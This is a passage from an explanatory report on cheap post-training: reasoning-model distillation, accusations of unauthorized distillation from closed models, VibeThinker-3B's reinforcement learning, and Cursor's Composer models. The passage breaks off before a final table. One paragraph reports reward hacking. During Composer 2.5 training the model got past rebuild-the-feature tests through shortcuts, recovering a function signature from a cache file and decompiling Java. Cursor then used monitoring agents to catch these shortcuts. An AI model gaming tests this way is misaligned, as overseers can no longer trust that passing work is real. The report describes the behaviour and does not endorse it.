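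Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data barely did. Narrow imitation also worked. Training the same LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling those in Natural Questions raised its score on that benchmark to 27%. These results suggest that imitation is not a cheap way to copy a whole chatbot, but that it might copy a single skill, especially into a better base model.

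### The cheap reasoning models of 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that showed its full reasoning. DeepSeek used R1 to write about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems, and fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on them without any reinforcement learning. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.0%, compared with 79.8% for R1.

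University groups did similar work with far less data. The NovaSky team at Berkeley trained Sky-T1 on 17,000 examples in 19 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used only 1,000 examples, and training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, which costs about $20 at around $3 per processor-hour. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger set of 1.2 million examples, after more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose training data.

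| Student | Starting model | Teacher | Examples | Training cost | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | not given at release | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Sky-T1-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 17,000 | under $450 | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| s1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 1,000 | about $20 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
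| OpenThinker3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 1.2 million | not given | 53% (AIME 2025) | 54% |

The costs leave out pretraining, the teacher's own training and the researchers' failed attempts. The scores also come from different test setups. NovaSky measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 16.7% on AIME 2024 before training, while the s1 team measured the same model at 26.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. OpenThinker3 beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distillation by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. But DeepSeek's model scored about 33% in that comparison, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%.

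Part of the s1 result comes from a technique applied when the model is run. When the model was about to stop reasoning, a program added the word "Wait", and the model often went on to find an error. Without this technique, s1 scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, still a large gain from 1,000 examples.

DeepSeek's distilled models now look weak. The best of them, with 70 billion parameters, scored 65.2% on GPQA Diamond. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports 91.4% for that open-weight model and 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. Every model CAISI listed scored at least 97% on a mock AIME in the same format as the real exam.

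### Why reasoning traces worked better

The 2025 student models started from much stronger base models. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, while Meta pretrained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on one trillion. Since Qwen2.5-32B is also larger, its pretraining took about 45 times as much compute. Sky-T1's developers saw only modest improvement when they trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on their data.

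A thousand worked problems cannot teach much mathematics, so s1's gain must come mostly from eliciting what the model had already learned. The examples got it to work at length, check its work and try other approaches. Choosing them well also mattered. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random from s1's pool of 59,000 gave only 36.7% on AIME 2024, while training on the whole pool gave 53.3%.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces that ended in wrong answers made it only 3.2 points less accurate than training it on traces that ended in correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps within the traces lowered accuracy much more. Guha and colleagues also saw little benefit from filtering out wrong answers. By contrast, checking the solutions roughly doubled the gain in the programming-puzzle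 experiment that Davidson and colleagues described. One likely reason for the difference is that a wrong puzzle solution teaches the student little, whereas a long trace can demonstrate sound reasoning even if it ends in an arithmetic error.

Developers in the second wave also aimed at narrower skills, namely mathematics, code and science, and measured success by correct answers. This approach was close to the narrow imitation that had already worked in 2023.

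Google quickly went from showing Gemini's reasoning traces to hiding them, which made the model less useful to outsiders as a teacher. Fear of distillation is a likely reason, according to the newsletter Interconnects.

### The dispute over unauthorized distillation

Closed models can also serve as teachers for anyone able to buy enough responses. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict training competitors on their models' outputs, though distillation is not in itself illegal, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) notes. A LawAI commentary argues that neither copyright nor patent law fits distillation well.

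Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said account metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Also in February, OpenAI told members of a House committee that it had seen signs of continuing distillation attempts by DeepSeek, according to Defense One (2026).

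On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made the same accusation in a memorandum, alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China. The office promised to share information with American companies, help them develop defenses and consider ways to hold the distillers accountable, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes.

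More detailed accusations followed in September. Three US agencies, including the FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They accused Moonshot of using 18 American models to train Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic separately attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

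Most of the public answers have come from the Chinese government. Its embassy called the April allegations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless in September and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models.

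The two sides' factual claims are partly compatible. Chinese officials defend distillation in general, and Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method that labs routinely use on their own models. It is harder to establish how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports. Just Security, which favors sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular lab.

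The content of the exchanges matters more than their number. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number of examples used in the R1 distillations, but s1 needed only 1,000 examples. Anthropic said DeepSeek asked Claude, among other things, to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses against rubrics. Both kinds of exchange are more useful for training than ordinary chat.

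Cutting off the supply of reasoning text is a better test of how much distillation matters. In October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the reasoning text distillers extracted from Claude by a factor of 10 to 100, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). In November, Z.ai missed the planned release date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on such safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that anonymous account is right, distillation mattered to Z.ai's schedule. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model.

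Most of this dispute concerns labs that pretrain their own models, so it falls outside decentralized post-training. But outsiders start from those labs' weights, so if the labs depend on closed American models, the outsiders indirectly depend on them too.

### Do distilled models fall short of the original?

The White House office also claimed in the April memorandum that models from unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they appear comparable on selected benchmarks. If so, the open models' scores overstate how close they are to the frontier.

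*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), published the day after the memorandum, offers a counterexample. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. Lebovic tested both models on ten scenarios, each built around a real security flaw that his team had found but not made public, so the models could not have memorized the flaws. GLM-5.1 did better overall than Opus 4.6, as did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which was also allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6. The previous large Qwen model had scored well on public benchmarks but did badly on this test, which suggests that the test could expose the weakness the White House described.

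Ten scenarios are a small sample, and all of them test one skill. A refusal by Claude would also count as a failure, even if it could have completed the task. And GLM-5.1 scored below Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the frontier models of the time. Still, the result refutes the strong version of the claim, that a distilled model must be worse than its teacher at everything.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the next version, cover more ground. The scores below are percentages. Apart from PortBench, all the tests are public.

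| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
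| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 matches the closed models on mathematics and is close on science, but trails Claude Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench. With standard errors of 4 to 5 points, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on its own uncontaminated software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly below even Opus 4.6.

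This fits the White House's description better than Lebovic's result does, but it has other explanations. The mathematics tests are too easy to separate these models, so the near-ties there are weak evidence. PortBench is also the only private test in the table, and it involves long stretches of independent work, where GLM-5.2 may be weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, by fitting a statistical model to 15 benchmarks. In that statistical model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between an AI model's ability and a task's difficulty.

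Neither source makes a controlled comparison between a student and a teacher, because nobody outside Z.ai knows what the GLM models were trained on. Together, the results support a modest version of the memorandum's claim. An alleged student can match or beat its supposed teacher at finding and exploiting security flaws while remaining behind it in software engineering.

### Passing the teacher

Both imitation losses are lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so further training on them moves the student closer to the teacher but not beyond it.

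In practice, a student can sometimes outperform its teacher. It may know things from its own pretraining that the teacher does not. The developer can also train it on only the teacher's best attempts. If a teacher solves a problem in one attempt out of four, sixteen attempts will include a correct solution 99% of the time, and a student trained on that solution may learn to solve such problems on the first try. Sky-T1 scored 56.8% on GPQA Diamond and its teacher scored 52.5%, but the benchmark has only 198 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A student's results also depend on more than its teacher's strength. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on benchmarks.

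Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores the student's answers without comparing them to the teacher's. It works only if the student already succeeds sometimes, because if every attempt fails, they all get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. Distillation can supply those first successes. *DeepScaleR* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for about $4,500. This raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 28.8%, which it had reached through imitation alone, to 43.1%, still far below R1's 79.8%. The VibeThinker models take the same approach further.

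A teacher can also contribute to this stage. Anthropic said that distillers used Claude to generate tasks for reinforcement learning as well as answers to copy. A student trained on its own attempts at such tasks can exceed the teacher, because inventing or grading a problem is often easier than solving it. Exploiting security flaws suits this kind of training because an exploit either works or fails. This may help explain Lebovic's result.

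DeepSeek tested how much a small model gains from having a teacher. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher. The same base model reached 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's examples, which contained ways of reasoning that the smaller model had not developed by itself in that time. DeepSeek later reported that R1's post-training cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $5.6 million of compute for its base model. Sky-T1's $450 training run benefited from similar spending on its teacher.

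The teacher can be an open-weight model from outside the United States, as R1 and QwQ showed, but a well-funded lab has to build it first. Outsiders who distill from an open-weight teacher also start with its lag behind the frontier, and need their own reinforcement learning or better data to catch up.

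## VibeThinker-3B and reinforcement learning on small models

VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, is a test of how much reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve a small model. In *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026), researchers at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo report that the model's scores in competition mathematics are close to those of models more than 200 times its size.

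Weibo built VibeThinker-3B from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, and kept its architecture, as Sebastian Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* points out. The gains over the base model therefore come from post-training by a company that did not pretrain it.

### Synthetic data and fine-tuning

The team began with mathematics problems that had reliable answers and programming problems that had tests. They turned these into new problems by combining concepts or changing constraints, had stronger models solve each new problem several times, and took the most common answer as correct. The report does not name the stronger models. The team kept several different solutions to each problem, all of which had passed a check, and removed examples that shared word sequences with the evaluation sets.

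The first of two fine-tuning rounds used all the reasoning data. The second used only traces that were at least 5,000 tokens long and came from problems that an earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, had got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

The team saved copies of the model during both rounds. For each subject, they picked the copy that found the most valid solutions when allowed several attempts, then merged the chosen copies into one model. They wanted to give reinforcement learning a wide variety of correct solutions to reward.

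### The reinforcement learning objective

Reinforcement learning followed, first on mathematics, then code, then science. A program checked final answers in mathematics and science and ran tests on code. Before each stage, the team dropped problems the model always solved or never solved.

Their method, MGPO, is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at the same problem.

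1. Sample G answers to a problem. Give answer i a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Let p be the share of correct answers.
2. Compute each answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
3. Give the problem a weight that is highest when the model solves it half the time: w = e^(−γD), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5) and γ is a positive constant.
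4. Adjust the model to increase J, averaged over problems:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ w Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) w Aᵢ].

Here |yᵢ| is the length of answer i in tokens, and ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives to token t of that answer, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. Increasing J makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once a token's probability has moved that far in the desired direction, moving it further doesn't increase J.

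The table shows the result for eight attempts, with γ set to 1 for illustration.

| Correct attempts | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.73 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.73 |

Plain GRPO already favors problems of medium difficulty. If p is the fraction of attempts that solve a problem, the average size of the advantages in a group is 2√(p(1 − p)). This is 1 for a problem solved in half of the attempts and 0.66 for one solved once in eight attempts. MGPO's weight lowers the 0.66 to 0.48. This is a modest change to a standard method, and the choice of problems and the quality of the checks may well matter more.

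With the 1.5B model, the team had saved compute by starting with a short limit on answer length and raising it later. With the 3B model, the same approach damaged reasoning by cutting off long answers early in training, and raising the limit later did not fully repair it. The team therefore allowed 64,000 tokens from the start.

### Shorter answers and self-distillation

Once the model had become accurate at mathematics, a further stage trained it to be brief. Among the correct answers to a problem, the team moved some reward from long ones to short ones:

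r′ᵢ = rᵢ + 0.2 × (sᵢ − s̄) / max |sⱼ − s̄|,

where sᵢ is 1 divided by the answer's length, s̄ is the average of these values over the correct answers, and the maximum is taken over the same answers. Three correct answers of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens would get rewards of 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. The total is still 3, so correct answers as a group gain nothing over wrong ones.

To limit forgetting between subjects, the team collected correct solutions from the copies of the model saved after the mathematics, code and science stages, and fine-tuned a single model on them. They favored solutions to which this student model gave a fairly low average probability per token, because it had the most to learn from them, but discarded those with extremely low probability as likely errors. A final round of reinforcement learning covered instruction following, using both automatic format checks and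 a model as judge.

### Scores beside larger models

The scores below are percentages from Weibo's report. HMMT is a mathematics competition like AIME, IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and LiveCodeBench and OJBench test competitive programming. Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
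|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 89.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 73.8 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 93.2 | 90.0 | 75.6 | 81.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 90.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 95.4 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not public | 95.1 | 92.9 | 78.5 | 84.8 | – | 87.0 |
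| Gemini 3 Pro | not public | 91.7 | 97.5 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B scores close to the large models on AIME 2026 but falls behind on harder tests. On OJBench, it trails Kimi K2.5 by 16 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 20. The comparison models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so matching them would not mean matching the best models of December 2026.

On GPQA Diamond, which requires broad scientific knowledge, VibeThinker-3B is 10 to 22 points behind the larger models. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning relies on a few reusable procedures that fit into a small model, while storing facts takes more parameters. This is plausible, but size cannot explain the whole gap, because Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2 with only a third more parameters. Qwen3.5-4B's newer base model, or Weibo's heavy focus on mathematics and code, may account for some of the difference.

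Raschka cautions that the other models' scores come from their developers' reports and public leaderboards rather than one shared test setup. He also sets aside a higher AIME 2026 score of 97.1. To get that score, VibeThinker-3B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, checked five key claims in each, and gave more weight to answers whose claims held up, which takes far more computation than a single attempt.

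The best evidence against contamination comes from eight LeetCode programming contests held between April 25 and May 31, 2026, after training had finished, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. The model tried each of the 32 problems four times and passed every hidden test in 123 of the 128 attempts, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Memorized test answers could hardly produce this result. The result is weaker evidence of general programming ability, since Claude Opus 4.6 passed 111, fewer than the much smaller GPT-5 mini.

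### Cost and missing tests

Weibo has not disclosed the total GPU hours or the full cost of VibeThinker-3B. Its report also includes no experiments that remove each stage and retrain the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the teachers' solutions, MGPO, the brevity stage or self-distillation.

*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the 1.5B version took about 3,900 hours on H800 graphics processors, or $7,800 at $2 per hour. The model scored 74.4 on AIME 2025, up from the base model's 4.3 and above the 70.0 of DeepSeek-R1, whose post-training cost $294,000. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 46.7, below R1's 71.5. The 3B model probably cost more to train, since it is twice as large and went through more stages with longer answers.

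The $7,800 excludes the cost of Alibaba's pretraining. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens takes roughly 1.6 × 10^23 operations. At 40% of peak speed, that would take more than 100,000 H800 hours, about 30 times what Weibo used.

### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning of this kind teaches a model anything new or only elicits what it learned in pretraining. The 1.5B base model's scores are consistent with a good deal of elicitation. It got 16.4% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among four options would get 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Some of the later gain may come simply from answering in the required format.

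A common way to look for hidden ability is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 18% and pass@256 is 99%. If training raises a base model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on another from 2% to zero, average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

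Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They compared public models trained by reinforcement learning, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with their starting models. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128.

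On AIME 2024, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. Because a model given many attempts can reach a right answer by luck, the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, at least one solution was sound.

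By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model beat its base model at every k, which Yue and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher. VibeThinker-3B was trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning, and its report gives no pass@k curves that would help separate their effects. However, its developers' account is close to the elicitation view. They use fine-tuning on teachers' solutions to widen the range of what the model can do, and reinforcement learning to make the correct solutions more likely.

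### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing habits, the rewards may not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

The gain seems to come partly from the model writing Python code more often while it reasons. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the base model did this in about 65% of its answers and the model trained on random rewards did so in more than 90%. Answers with code were more often right. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this shift to the clip function, which can amplify behavior that was already common even though random rewards favor no answer on average.

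Contamination could also explain the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, recounts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama models improved little or got worse. But other researchers have seen gains in models outside the Qwen family and argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter, so the review leaves the question open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that some experiments found no consistent benefit from random rewards.

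*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed. Luck in which answers got rewarded cannot explain the difference, so it must come from what each checkpoint had already learned.

This matters for VibeThinker because both versions start from Qwen2.5 models. Xu and colleagues reply that their 1.5B model did well on competitions held in 2025, after Alibaba had released the base model in September 2024. The dates rule out contamination of the base model, but not of the fine-tuning data, which Weibo took mostly from public datasets and filtered to remove matching runs of ten words. The 3B model's LeetCode results are stronger evidence, because the problems came out after the model was trained.

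### Evidence for new abilities

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models had not trained long enough. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's ProRL, a prolonged run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar puzzles but plateaued on others. The survey concludes that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in principle there is no hard limit, but many answers are too unlikely to turn up during training.

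More training on the same problems can also lower pass@256. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on one set of problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Their explanation follows from the formula. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, p is around 1/8 and pass@256 is practically 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of answers the model tries. A falling average could therefore hide gains on other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Such problems have no effect under plain GRPO because every advantage is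 zero. This experiment instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes the model less likely to repeat it.

Some problems also went from no successes in 256 attempts to at least one during ordinary training. This is weaker evidence, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Some apparently new abilities may therefore have existed before training.

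*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps that the model can already take, which then combine into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so it will look incapable even at k = 256. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 12% of the time. The two sides of the debate could describe this same change as elicitation or as a new ability.

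*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent in the first checkpoints of a training run and active by the end. The paper concludes from them that training creates some features from scratch, but 13 is a small fraction of a model's features, and most of the features that training strengthened already existed.

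On balance, short runs of reinforcement learning on a small model mostly make it reliable at what it could already do occasionally, while longer or better-aimed runs can add new abilities on some tasks. The gain in reliability alone is very useful to an outsider. A model that is right once in 256 attempts is no use to someone who cannot check its answers, and even someone who can check them has to pay for all the attempts.

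### Checkable tasks on a borrowed base

VibeThinker advanced the frontier only for tasks whose answers a program can check, and only at a low price. The 1.5B version shows that an outside team can make a model very strong at competition mathematics for less than $8,000 of compute, and the 3B version extends this to short programming problems that are new to the model. Both depended on a base model that Alibaba had paid to pretrain, and the 3B model also learned from stronger teacher models. Neither result shows that the same methods would work where no program can check the answer.

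Most commercial software work also differs from contest problems because it requires the model to use tools and make a long series of changes to a large codebase. VibeThinker-3B does not officially support tool calling or full agent workflows, according to its Hugging Face page. Its developers suggested there that users try adding these abilities with further fine-tuning, which would be cheap on a model this small. One user who tried this on a single gaming graphics card reported that the resulting model was prone to overthinking.

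## Composer and INTELLECT-3: large-scale post-training outside the frontier labs

Two companies have used far more computing power than Weibo did to post-train much larger models that others had pretrained. Anysphere, usually called Cursor after its code editor, trains coding models called Composer for that editor. Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power, trains the INTELLECT models and publishes them along with its data and software.

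### The base model behind Composer

When Composer 1 came out in October 2025, Cursor's researcher Sasha Rush avoided saying whether it was a fine-tune of an existing open model, as Willison noted. The March 2026 launch post for Composer 2 did not mention a base model either. A developer then found an identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's API responses, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on this open-weight model from Moonshot, and a co-founder acknowledged the omission. Moonshot said it had authorized the use through a partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, starts from the same weights.

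Cursor itself supplied most of the compute behind Composer. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor vice president's statement that only about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model, so Cursor used about three times as much compute as had gone into Kimi K2.5. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's share rose to 85%, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), or 5.7 times the base model's compute. Fine-tuning in the survey by Davidson and colleagues typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Composer is therefore useful evidence of what a rich company can do without pretraining its own model, but it shows little about cheap fine-tuning.

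Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team chose Kimi K2.5 from three open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 answered 83% of questions about programming libraries correctly, compared with 79% for GLM-5 and 69% for DeepSeek V3.2. It also ran efficiently on Cursor's systems, though DeepSeek V3.2 was better at predicting Cursor's private code and keeping track of edits to a file. The team ignored scores on agent tasks because reinforcement learning changes them so much that they are poor predictors of the final model's performance.

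### Training inside the product

Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. To test whether this helps later training, the team trained three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model this way for different amounts, then applied identical reinforcement learning to each. The models that had become better at predicting code then received higher rewards.

Reinforcement learning then took place in copies of the product:

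1. Start a virtual machine that holds a codebase and the tools Composer has in the editor, including file editing, a command line, code search and web search.
2. Give the model a task and let it work through many rounds of tool calls. Repeat this several times for each task.
3. Score the finished code for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. Add smaller rewards for style and communication, and subtract a penalty for effort.
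4. Make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

A separate copy of Cursor's servers ran tools such as code search, so the model trained with the same software its users would have. Cursor's platform can run hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in one cluster.

VibeThinker's method divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, but Composer's does not. If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, dividing would give the last one an advantage of −1.73, so training would strongly discourage an attempt that was almost as good as the others. Without the division, its advantage is −0.0075.

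The effort penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for illustration, going from 0 to 3 units of effort costs 2 points, while going from 96 to 99 costs 0.3. The model therefore has a strong reason to be quick on easy tasks and little reason to cut short a hard one.

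A single reward at the end of a task gives little information about which of several hundred tool calls went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a form of self-distillation that the company added for this model. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the training system inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The model is then trained to bring its probabilities without the hint closer to those it produces with the hint.

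Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. The model sometimes found shortcuts. Once, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Automatic tests can reward such shortcuts, so Cursor used monitoring agents to find them.

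Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improves a model's performance on a single attempt but doesn't widen the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. During Composer 2's training, both the average score and the best score out of K attempts rose. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model learned new solutions. One possible reason for the difference is that Composer 2 never trained on the same task twice, whereas Chen and colleagues found that solutions became less varied when they repeated one set of problems for many epochs. This doesn't settle the dispute, since Yue's starting models outperformed the trained ones only at tens or hundreds of attempts, which take a lot of compute to run on long coding tasks.

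### Composer against closed models and Moonshot's own

The table shows percentage scores from the technical report, with developers' own figures in parentheses where they differ. CursorBench uses real tasks from Cursor's engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual uses software bugs in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks. The prices come from *Cursor’s new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5*.

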